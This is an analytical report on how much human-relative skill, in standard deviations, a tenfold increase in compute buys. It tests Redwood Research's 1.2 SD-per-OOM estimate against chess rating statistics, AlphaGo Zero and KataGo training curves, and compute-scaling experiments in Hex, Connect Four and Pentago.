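# How much skill a tenfold increase in compute buys near the human expert range

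## The question and the units it needs

AI systems tend to improve with the logarithm of the computing power their developers use, so each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before. In games, examinations and programming contests, researchers can compare AI systems with people on the same tasks. One way to describe progress is therefore to ask how far up the range of human ability a system moves when its compute grows tenfold, and whether it keeps moving at that rate after it matches the best people.

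Forecasters ask this question because they need to convert compute into skill. Some try to estimate how fast AI would advance once AI systems can do AI research, and they express their answers in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, of compute or its equivalent. An estimate that a year of automated research would yield six OOMs doesn't by itself show what the resulting systems could do. Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates a gain of around 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of professional skill per OOM, with "huge error bars". This report tests that figure. Other evidence gives anything from about 1 to about 6 SDs per OOM, and over six OOMs, raising the rate from 1 to 4 would raise the total gain from 6 SDs to 24.

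A rate per OOM means that each equal gain in skill multiplies the compute required by the same factor. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, a gain of 2.4 SDs takes a hundred times the compute and a gain of 3.6 SDs takes a thousand times, while a doubling (0.3 of an OOM) brings only 0.36 SDs. Charts of these results use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such charts are rare in science and technology, and that people need them when an outcome is extremely insensitive to its input. A straight line on one of these charts can look like steady progress even though the cost is growing exponentially.

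### Training, inference and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a system, and it is a one-time expense. Inference compute is the number of operations that the trained system uses for each move or answer, including any search through possible continuations, so its cost recurs with every use. A chess program can gain strength from either. Its developers can train it for longer, or they can leave it unchanged and let it search for ten minutes per move instead of one. A claim that a program gained a certain number of points from "ten times the compute" therefore means little unless we know which kind of compute increased.

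Effective compute adjusts the number of operations used in training to account for better methods, which it expresses as the extra training that would have had the same effect. Greenblatt takes his definition from researchers at Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI, who describe it as the increase in scale "needed to match a given model performance absent innovation". The measure therefore needs a reference date. If a system trained with 10^24 operations performs as well as one trained with 10^25 operations using the methods of two years earlier, its effective compute relative to those methods is 10^25.

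Ten times more hardware and ten times better algorithms can have different effects. Suppose a laboratory has trained a system with 10^24 operations, then acquires ten times as many chips and runs the same recipe with 10^25. To use the larger budget well, the developers enlarge both the model and the data. The model grows about threefold, or half an OOM, by the rule of thumb in the Redwood Research essay. The new system is more skilled, and each of its answers takes about three times as many operations. Since the laboratory now has ten times the chips, it can still run about three times as many copies as before.

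Now suppose the laboratory had bought nothing and had found a better training method, one that reproduces the old system with 10^23 operations. By definition the method is worth one OOM of effective compute. What it brings depends on how the laboratory uses it:

- The laboratory can train the old system again at a tenth of the price and gain no skill whatever.
- It can spend the full 10^24 operations and hope for the system that 10^25 would have given under the old recipe. But the tenfold saving is a measurement at the old level of performance, and at a higher level the saving may be threefold or thirtyfold.

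Some advances only make a system cheaper to run, which allows more copies but doesn't make each copy any better. If a new method does something that no amount of training with older methods would have achieved, it can't be converted into a finite amount of training compute.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 is for effective compute that comes from better software. Experiments more often vary the number of actual operations, because researchers can count those. Anyone who compares such an experiment with his figure needs to justify the comparison, because the two kinds of compute have little in common beyond the name and the unit.

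### Elo ratings

In competitive games the usual measure of skill is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two players predicts their expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a player who stands d points above an opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

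With a gap of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562, or 64%. With a gap of 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316 and the expected score is 76%. With a gap of 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1 and the expected score is 91%. Over ten games, a player rated 400 points higher should score about nine points, such as from nine wins and a loss or eight wins and two draws.

The formula turns rating differences into scoring ratios. A lead of 200 rating points means that the stronger player scores about 3.16 points for each point the weaker one scores, and a lead of 400 means ten for one, which is 3.16 times 3.16. Because the ratios multiply, the rating differences add. If Anna is rated 200 above Boris and Boris 200 above Clara, the formula treats Anna as 400 above Clara, whether or not the two have ever met. Elo originally used the normal curve instead of the logistic one used above. *Measuring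 Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a psychological study of opening play, follows his version and gives 75.8% for 200 points and 91.9% for 400, so the choice of curve hardly matters for gaps of this size.

The formula depends only on the rating difference d, so adding 500 points to every player on a federation's list would leave every prediction the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and differences are meaningful only within a pool of players connected by games, either directly or through common opponents. Hikaru Nakamura was rated 2807 in September 2025 on the list of FIDE, the international chess federation (Thimons, 2025, *Tidy Tuesday*). His record rating in blitz, or fast chess, on the playing site Chess.com is 3416 (Chess.com, *Chess Stats*). The two ratings involve different opponents, time limits and zero points, so the 609-point gap doesn't show how much better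 he plays online, or whether he plays better at all.

Likewise, a program that has only played copies of itself has a rating in a pool with no people. Its curve can show how quickly it improves, but nobody can mark the human range on that curve until the program or a related one plays opponents with human ratings.

The human range is the span from a beginner to the best living person at a task. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest rating anyone has held at 2882. Magnus Carlsen, who set that record, was rated 2839 in September 2025, so the range is a little over 2,000 points wide. Other games have less convenient scales. Go players traditionally hold ranks, which run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan professional. Grace notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020)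 that the top ranks seem to lie closer together than the lower ones, so gaining three ranks is a smaller improvement near the top than near the bottom.

### Standard deviations and ranks

Chess points, Go ranks and marks on a law-school admission test are different units, so forecasters who want to compare gains across them convert each gain to standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation measures how widely a population spreads around its average. If ability follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of people fall within one SD of the average and about 95% within two.

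SDs are easier to grasp as ranks. Greenblatt calculated the ranks below for a profession with two million members. The last column, added here, shows the factor by which each additional SD reduces the number of people still ahead.

| SDs above the median | Percentile | Rank in a field of two million | People ahead shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 84 | about 300,000 | 3 |
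| 2 | 98 | about 50,000 | 7 |
| 3 | 99.9 | about 2,700 | 17 |
| 4 | 99.997 | about 63 | 43 |
| 5 | 99.99997 | just above the best person | 110 |

Each additional SD shrinks the rank by a larger factor, so steady progress in SDs means proportionally faster and faster progress in rank. Gaining an SD in the middle of the field means overtaking some 700,000 people. Going from three SDs above the mean to four means overtaking about 2,600, but it shrinks the rank far more in proportion.

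The table also shows that, under a normal curve, only 63 members of the profession lie beyond 4 SDs and about half a person lies beyond 5. Past that point, SDs can still be calculated, but there are no people to measure. Describing a system as "three SDs above the best human" therefore assumes that the curve still means something at a level no human has reached. It also assumes that skill is normally distributed, which nobody has measured for most professions.

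### Turning a gain into standard deviations

There are two ways to express a gain in standard deviations (SDs). One starts from percentiles. The researcher takes the share of people the system beats before and after the gain and converts each share with the inverse normal function, which gives how many SDs above the mean a person must be to beat that share of a normally distributed population. The function turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1.0, 98% into 2.05 and 99.9% into 3.09, and the gain is the difference between the two converted values. A rise from the 50th to the 84th percentile is therefore about one SD, and so is a rise from the 98th to the 99.9th, although in the second case the system overtakes fewer than two people in a hundred. Greenblatt treats examination results this way.

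A researcher with ratings can divide the rating gap by the SD of ratings in the population. This doesn't require knowing the population mean or how many people are above or below either rating.

The two methods give the same result only if the ratings follow a normal distribution. The inverse normal function maps any ranking onto a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the ratings, whereas division changes only the unit.

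Chess shows how much the results can differ. A program that improves from 2500, the usual mark of a grandmaster, to 2800, which only a handful of people have reached, would score 85% against its former self by the Elo formula. A chess blog's post, *What is average anyway* (2019), gives the number of players on the FIDE list in each 100-point band from the 1000s to the 2800s. The total is about 350,000, with 703 in the 2500s, 227 in the 2600s, 35 in the 2700s and four in the 2800s. Placing everyone at the middle of their band gives a mean near 1670 and an SD of about 349 points.

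Dividing the 300-point gain by the SD of 349 gives 0.86 SDs. For the percentile method, the 969 players rated 2500 or above were the top 0.28% of the list, which corresponds to 2.77 SDs above the mean, and the four rated 2800 or above were the top 0.0011%, which corresponds to 4.24. That makes the gain 1.46 SDs, 70% more than division gives. The methods disagree because the ratings are not normally distributed at the top. A normal distribution with the same mean and SD would put about 210 players above 2800, rather than four.

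The August 2025 list departs from the curve in the opposite direction. Thimons found 201,015 players with a mean of 1745 and an SD of 225, so a bell curve predicts about 0.25 players above 2800. There were two in September. With the smaller SD, the same 300 points are now 1.33 SDs, but this is because the lists cover different players, not because grandmasters became more alike. The 2019 table starts at 1000 and the 2025 list at 1400, FIDE's present minimum. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) attributes the crowd of players at exactly 1400 to that minimum rather than to their skill. The 2025 list also evidently leaves out inactive players, since its 1,306 grandmasters match Chess.com's number for active ones. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, counted 502,209 people with a standard FIDE rating that spring.

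All these are tournament players. The population of everyone who plays chess is far larger, and nobody has rated it. The United Nations, on its page for World Chess Day, puts the number of adults who play regularly at 605 million. That figure goes back at least to AGON's *Chess Redux* (2012), a press release that cited YouGov polls in five countries, and it depends heavily on what counts as "regularly". YouGov's *How many Americans play and follow chess* found that 4% of Americans play regularly and a further 17% occasionally. Still, the percentile method needs only a head count and a rank. If we assume that nobody outside the 2019 list plays at grandmaster strength, the same 969 people are now the top 0.00016%, or 4.66 SDs above the average, and the same four people are at 5.68, so the gain shrinks to 1.0 SD.

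The 605 million figure is rough, but the result depends little on it. A forum thread, *Chess.com Rating Distribution*, gives almost 51 million players in that site's pool for rapid chess, and using that number instead changes the gain only from 1.0 to 1.1 SDs. Whatever the size of the pool, the number of people ahead of the program falls from 969 to four, a factor of about 240. A larger pool puts both positions further out along the curve, where each SD corresponds to a larger factor, so the same factor of 240 spans fewer SDs.

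Converting rating gaps to standard deviations (SDs) is harder for casual players, because the number of points per SD varies across their ratings. *Rapid Rating Percentiles*, by the Chess.com user racquetballCourt, lists ratings and percentiles copied from the profiles of players across the scale. In these data, one SD is about 360 points just below the middle of the pool and about 500 points between the 90th and 96th percentiles. One person collected the sample by hand, but a pool with a long upper tail would show this pattern, and no single points-per-SD figure would fit all of it.

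A narrower population has the opposite effect. For years FIDE listed only players at master level, above 2200 (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014, *Restricting range restricts conclusions*). Applying that threshold to the 2019 figures leaves about 21,000 people with an SD of about 90 points, and 300 points become 3.3 SDs by division and 1.9 by percentile. The German federation's records cover a broader population of more than 130,000 people, including hobby players and beginners (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016, *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*). They use a national scale that Vaci and Bilalić found to be essentially the same as Elo. The mean is 1592 and the SD is 369, so 300 points are 0.8 SDs.

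| Population | SD of ratings | 300 points divided by that SD | 2500 to 2800 by percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE list 2019, masters only | about 90 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| FIDE list August 2025 | 225 | 1.3 | |
| FIDE list 2019, everyone listed | about 349 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| German federation, hobby players included | 369 | 0.8 | |
| Everyone who plays regularly | no list | | 1.0 |

So an improvement of fixed size can be worth anywhere from 0.8 to 3.3 SDs, even in a game with better records of human skill than almost any other activity. This fourfold range arises before compute is considered, and it is nearly as wide as the range of published estimates. Two figures for SDs per OOM can disagree because one author was measuring against professionals and the other against the public.

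Psychologists often describe the Elo scale as having a theoretical SD of 200 points, but that figure was Elo's assumption about how much a single player's performances vary around that player's own average. Dividing by 200 to get 1.5 would be a mistake, because the figure does not measure how much players differ from one another. That spread is nearly twice as large in the German records.

Expressing skill in standard deviations does not make different populations comparable either. Vaci and colleagues plotted the average career of players on the FIDE list, which at that time left out most weak players, and on the German list, which did not. They then standardised each list by its own mean and spread, but the curves still differed. The FIDE players rose more slowly and declined faster late in life. The difference in who was listed had changed the shape of the curve as well as its scale, so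 an apparent slowdown near the top of the human range could also reflect who was included in the data.

Greenblatt admits to some mixing of this kind. He wants SDs within a profession but estimates them partly from SDs over much broader groups, such as everyone who takes the SAT, the American college admission test. He doubts that this changes his result much compared with the other sources of error. The chess figures partly support him. If SDs are calculated from percentiles, as he does for examinations, the choice of population changes the answer by a factor of about two, from 1.9 SDs among masters to 1.0 among everyone who plays. If they are calculated by dividing by the spread of ratings, it can change the answer by a factor of four. But a factor of two is not small when the estimate itself is 1.2, and the effect runs in one direction, because measuring a gain at the top against the general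 public gives fewer SDs than measuring the same gain against professionals.

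## Training curves of Go, chess and video-game systems that passed top players

To measure a rate in SDs per OOM, researchers need a system whose compute and skill they recorded as it passed through the human range. Game programs that learn by playing themselves come closest, because their developers test them repeatedly during training. The best known is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) called arguably the strongest Go player in history. Greenblatt estimates 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from one of its training curves. That is well above his overall figure of 1.2, so it matters how reliable an estimate from a single curve is.

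### How AlphaGo Zero learns

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, an estimate of who will win.

For each move, the program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

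The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training makes use of that difference. The program plays against itself and saves the share of visits each move received, π, and the eventual winner, z (+1 or −1). It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises low probabilities on moves the search favoured, and the third discourages large weights. A better network makes the next searches stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could take over generating training games.

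### Two runs and their ratings

Silver and colleagues trained the program twice, each time from random play.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

After 36 hours the smaller network was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. When the longer run ended, the researchers held a tournament between the versions at five seconds per move. The hardware column shows what each program used while playing. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

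| Program | Earlier result against people | Rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | none | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| The same network without search | none | 3,055 | |

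The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol connect this scale to human players. DeepMind included them because ratings based only on the programs' own games came out unrealistically high. Under the Elo formula, AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol imply a lead of about 240 points. That would put him near 3,500, though five games are far too few to establish a rating. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best humans, which would place them a little below 3,700. The scale also predicted results between programs reasonably well. Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies 87 wins in 100 games, and Zero won 89.

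### From the curve to standard deviations

Greenblatt read two points off the smaller network's curve by eye. At hour 15 the rating is about 2400, which he takes as the level of the 1000th-best human. At hour 40 it is about 4000, somewhat above the best human. The hardware and the network didn't change in between, so compute was proportional to training time. The gain therefore took 2.67 times as much compute, or 0.43 orders of magnitude.

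The ranks give the gain in skill. Greenblatt assumes a field of 100,000 to a million Go players:

- Among 100,000 players, the 1000th is in the top 1%, or 2.33 SDs above the mean, and the best is at 4.26. The difference is 1.9 SDs.
- Among a million, the 1000th is at 3.09 SDs and the best at 4.75, which makes the difference 1.7.

Dividing by 0.43 gives 3.9 to 4.6 SDs per OOM, and Greenblatt settles on "closer to 4". The estimate depends heavily on how the chart is read. It would be 3.2 to 3.7 if the curve reached 2400 at hour 12, and 4.8 to 5.6 if it did so at hour 18.

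A longer stretch of the same run yields a similar rate. Silver and colleagues describe the program's play at hour 3 as much like a human beginner's, with a greedy focus on capturing stones. Cumulative training compute grew by 1.12 OOMs between hours 3 and 40. A beginner is presumably no better than the median player, so the program gained at least 4.3 to 4.8 SDs over that stretch, or about 4 per OOM. The high rate therefore doesn't depend on where Greenblatt placed his first point, although any fault in the curve would affect both calculations.

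Dividing the 1,600 points by the spread of human ratings gives a much larger number. DeepMind published no such spread for Go, so this estimate uses the German chess federation's standard deviation (SD) of 369 points. The gain is then 4.3 SDs, and the rate is about 10 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. If the SD of Go ratings were twice as large, the rate would be about 5.

The two methods would agree only if one SD of Go skill were worth about 820 to 960 points. Judged by percentile, the gap between the 1000th player and the best is 1.7 to 1.9 SDs in a field of this size, however many points it covers. In chess it covers about 350 points, since the 1000th player on the 2019 FIDE list was rated around 2500 and the best in the 2800s. In Go, on Greenblatt's reading, it covers well over 1,000. Draws account for some of the difference. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering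 Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess compared with Go. The number of points per SD in chess is therefore probably too small to use for Go, and the estimate of 10 SDs per OOM is probably too high.

### What one run leaves out

Forecasters want to know how much better a system would be if its developers had ten times the compute and used it well. The curve from a single training run doesn't measure this, because the developers planned the whole run around its final compute budget.

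One part of that plan is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Developers lower it late in a run so that the network can settle, and its play often improves sharply when they do. The clearest example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses a modified form of AlphaGo Zero's method. According to KataGo's training record, the main network of its 2020 run had 1,690 points on day 145. The developers then lowered the learning rate in two steps, and by day 157 the network had reached 1,919. Training time grew by only 8%, or 0.033 of an OOM, so a naive calculation gives about 7,000 points per OOM.

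Greenblatt mentions learning-rate decay as a reason to distrust his figure, but it may not affect the part of the training curve he used. AlphaGo Zero's learning rate first dropped after 400,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If the steps were evenly spaced over the three days, the drop came around hour 41, just after his second point. If the pace was slightly uneven, the drop could have come before that point.

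The size of the network is a more serious problem. A large network is slow, and its extra capacity helps little early in training. A developer with only 15 hours on AlphaGo Zero's hardware would do better with a smaller network, which could play more games in that time and would probably end above 2400. The gain from increasing compute from 15 to 40 hours' worth would then be smaller than the curve suggests. Greenblatt saw signs of this in the longer run, where the 40-block network seemingly needed more compute than the 20-block one to reach both 2400 and 4000.

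Comparing the two runs also gives a rate of improvement beyond the human range. The larger network needs about twice as much compute per position and played six times as many games, so its run used roughly 12 times as much compute as the whole smaller run, and about 21 times as much as the smaller run had used by hour 40. The larger network reached 5,185, compared with 4,000 for the smaller one at hour 40, a gain of 1,185 points over 1.3 OOMs, or about 890 points per OOM. Even this overstates the gain from training, because the 5,185 comes from a tournament with five seconds per move and the 4,000 from games at 0.4 seconds. Between hours 15 and 40 of the smaller run, the rate was about 3,750 points per OOM. If 900 points are worth one SD, as Greenblatt's reading implies, the rate falls from about 4 SDs per OOM to about 1 once the program is past the best humans.

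### KataGo's growing network

KataGo's runs are closer to what a forecaster wants, because the developers started with a small network and replaced it with larger ones during training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports the strength of each network size in the main 2019 run. Wu rated the networks against Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, on a scale where ELF is near zero. This report adds the GPU-days column, which counts only the GPUs that generated games.

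| Network | Day of training | GPU-days so far | Rating | Wu's rough description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.75 | 12 | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks | 1.75 | 28 | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 blocks | 7.5 | 164 | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 blocks | 19 | 440 | +76 | superhuman |

KataGo gained 1,352 points over 1.56 OOMs from the first row to the last, or about 865 points per OOM. That is less than a quarter of the rate in the part of AlphaGo Zero's curve that Greenblatt used, and close to the rate between AlphaGo Zero's two runs.

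The table also gives a second estimate in SDs. KataGo's record describes an earlier run, from February 2019, as reaching up to "just barely superhuman", and the main run passed that level after three and a half days, or 68 GPU-days. That is 0.75 OOMs more compute than the 12 GPU-days it took to reach the amateur level. If we treat Wu's strong or top amateur as Greenblatt's 1000th-best player, the gain is again 1.7 to 1.9 SDs, and the rate is 2.2 to 2.6 SDs per OOM. The skill labels are imprecise, and assuming a somewhat weaker or stronger amateur would change the result. But this run adapted the size of its network to its budget, and its rate is little more than half that of the AlphaGo Zero curve.

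KataGo's data also show how much a rating depends on the opponents. When the developers later rated the same four networks in a pool of KataGo versions, the gap between the weakest and the strongest was 2,054 points instead of 1,352. The search settings differed slightly, but DeepMind had warned of this kind of widening, since programs from one family tend to beat their own earlier versions by more than they beat unrelated programs. DeepMind rated the versions along AlphaGo Zero's curve mainly by playing them against one another, so some of the 1,600 points may come from the same effect.

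Wu's main contribution was to reduce the compute needed for training. KataGo passed ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years, whereas ELF had taken 74 GPU-years. Wu estimates that the main Go run of DeepMind's AlphaZero took 41 TPU-years. The fiftyfold saving over ELF equals 1.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and Wu used nearly all of it to train on fewer chips rather than to make KataGo stronger. In their closest match, KataGo led ELF by only 69 Elo points, give or take 36.

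He also measured the gain from better methods at fixed compute. In two-day runs, he removed one technique at a time and recorded how many rating points the program lost and how much longer it took to reach the same rating. Without global pooling, which lets the network consider the whole board at once, KataGo was 176 points weaker and took 1.6 times as long to train to a given level. A factor of 1.6 is 0.20 of an OOM, so the gain was about 860 points per OOM. Across all six techniques he removed, the same calculation gives about 550 to 870. These runs ended at about the strength of a human professional, so, like Greenblatt's figure, they concern the return on better software near the top of the human range. Dividing by the German chess spread gives roughly 1.5 to 2.4 SDs per OOM, or less if Go ratings are more spread out.

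KataGo's next run lasted 157 days and ended in June 2020. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts its compute at 6,730 GPU-days, about 13 times that of the 2019 run. The later run's final network was about 1,010 points stronger on KataGo's own scale, a gain of about 900 points per tenfold increase in compute. The newer methods were also 1.5 to 2 times as efficient, and counting that as extra effective compute lowers the gain to 710 to 780 points.

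Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020 and had contributed over 106 million games by September 2026. In August 2026 they began moving self-play to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. KataGo's public page plots the ratings of its networks. These may be mildly inflated, according to the page, because KataGo networks play only one another. The developers have changed the architecture and training methods several times during the run, so the curve combines the effects of more compute and better software. The page also gives an estimate of 150 to 250 points for each doubling of playing speed, or 500 to 830 per OOM of inference compute.

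### Without search

AlphaGo Zero's network, trained for 40 days, has an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also puts the gain from search at around 2,000 points. Without search, the network is weaker than AlphaGo Fan and probably a few hundred points below the best humans of the time. It is also about 950 points weaker than the smaller network was with search at hour 40 of its training, when that network had used about one twenty-first as much training compute.

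Greenblatt thinks the returns to training might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without search, and he leaves open whether that is the better comparison for other kinds of AI. DeepMind reported the bare network's rating only at the end of the long run. At hour 15 of the short run, with 1.75 OOMs less training compute, its rating must have been below the 2,400 it reached with search. If it was only slightly lower, the bare network gained about 650 points by the end of the long run, or 370 per OOM. If search already added 2,000 points at hour 15, the bare network was rated about 400 and gained 2,650, or about 1,500 per OOM. At 900 points per SD, these rates are 0.4 and 1.7 SD per OOM. The data are compatible with a rate of 1, but also with rates of 0.5 or 1.5.

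With search, Greenblatt's range is 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. He read the upper end off the curve. He doesn't calculate the lower end, but he gives three reasons to expect less than 4: the learning rate, the size of the network, and his impression that progress around the human range was slower than a rate of 4 would predict. KataGo's 2.2 to 2.6 supports the lower half of the range.

### Comparing different AlphaGo versions

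Comparing separate systems avoids the problems of a single run, but the systems also differ in method. The rating rose by 595 points from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, by 1,119 from Lee to Master, and by 327 from Master to Zero. DeepMind's paper gives no training compute for the first three systems, so these gains can't be converted directly into points per tenfold increase in compute.

Even with good compute figures, dividing the whole gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero by the growth in training compute would overstate the effect of compute, because much of the gain came from Zero's new design. Silver and colleagues compared the two designs by training four networks on the same set of games. Replacing Lee's type of layers with Zero's added over 600 Elo points, and merging Lee's two separate networks into one added about another 600. Together, these changes could account for some 1,200 of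 the 1,446 points between Lee and Zero. Zero also needed only 4 TPUs to play, compared with Lee's 48.

Greenblatt guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the human range substantially more slowly than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. He calls his evidence circumstantial and invites others to confirm it.

### Chess and video games

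AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go with the same algorithm. In the December 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues report that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi champion Elmo after less than 2, and AlphaGo Lee after 8. AlphaGo Zero had needed 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, but the two times are not comparable because the systems trained on different hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games.

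Chess programs were well past the best humans by 2017, so AlphaZero's progress after hour 4 shows how much skill training adds above the human range. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts its self-play at about 20 million games by hour 4 and 44 million by hour 9. The fully trained program then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, a 64% score that corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. If the two programs were level at hour 4, AlphaZero gained those 100 points in about 0.35 of an OOM, or roughly 280 per OOM. With the SDs of the two FIDE lists, 349 and 225 points, that is 0.8 to 1.3 SDs per OOM. The figure is rough because AlphaZero had drawn level at one second per move but played the match at one minute per move, and because the many draws reduced its measured lead.

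Two video-game systems also reached the top of the human range, both in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated players of the strategy game StarCraft II, which is 2.9 SDs above the mean by the percentile method. A single ladder position isn't enough to calculate how many SDs a tenfold increase in compute adds, and AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it was already some way up the range before it started to learn from its own play. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, after ten months of training. OpenAI tracked its skill against compute throughout, but in games against other versions of the program, so the curve gives no rate in SDs.

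## Experiments that vary compute in board games

A single training run can't show how skilled an agent would be with a different amount of compute, so some researchers train many agents with different amounts and keep the best agent for each amount. They call the line through those agents the compute frontier. A frontier takes hundreds of agents, so researchers use games that take little compute to learn, and few people hold ratings in those games.

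### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A Hex board can be any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game along with the compute. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The largest training budget for each board size rose from 10^12 operations on the 3×3 board to 10^17 on the 9×9 board. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models at intervals during training and had them play some 700 million games against each other.

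An Elo scale has no natural zero, so Jones assigned a rating of 0 to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best agents won half their games against it.

The frontier has three parts on every board. At first it is flat, because a very small budget buys nothing better than random play. Then it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and at zero it goes flat again, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Jones fitted all seven boards with one formula, in which b is the length of the board's side and C is the number of training operations:

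rating = 510 · log10(C) − 430 · b − 4400

The rating can't fall below 570 − 270b, the level of random play, or rise above 0.

The slope is about 500 Elo points per OOM on every board. An agent with ten times its opponent's training compute should score about 95%. Each step up in board size makes perfect play seven times as expensive. On the 9×9 board, random play is 1,860 points below perfect play, so the whole climb takes about 3.6 OOMs. On the 3×3 board it is 240 points below, and the climb takes half an OOM. (In his text Jones has this distance growing by 500 points per board size, but the fitted coefficient is 270, which agrees better with the 2,000 points he gives for the 9×9 board.)

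Elo ratings can mislead when strategies beat one another in a cycle, so Jones also rated every agent by its games against a single top agent. The frontiers had the same shape, and the slope was 600. He then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone. It predicted the results on the larger ones, with an error that shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit.

### A straight line in Elo is a power law in strength

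Jones's result has a simpler form, which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, derive from the Bradley–Terry model of contests. The model gives each player a strength γ and sets the expected score of player i against player j at

γi / (γi + γj)

With ratings written as r = 400 · log10(γ), this is the Elo formula again. If the rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute C, then

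γ ∝ C^α, where α = c / 400

The expected score between two agents then depends only on the ratio of their compute, however large or small both budgets are.

Neumann and Gros measured the exponent α in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens and must rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They repeated each training run six times with different random seeds and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 agents. A Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from and a Pentago player up to 288, but α was 0.55 in both games.

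| Case | α | Elo points per OOM of training compute | Expected score with twice the compute | With ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 510 | 71% | 95% |
| Highest random number wins | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 70% |

The second row is a toy model that Jones describes. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with C numbers beats a player with D numbers with probability C / (C + D), so strength equals compute and α is exactly 1. Jones noticed that his Hex agents behaved much like this. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, although his fitted slope is somewhat steeper. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same 400 points per OOM as a reference line for language-model agents, because an agent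 would gain that much by making more independent attempts.

Nobody has explained why Hex has more than twice the slope of Connect Four. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they only widened theirs. They also left most training settings at their defaults and expect that tuning could change the exponents. Their data are better evidence for the straight line than for the figure of 220.

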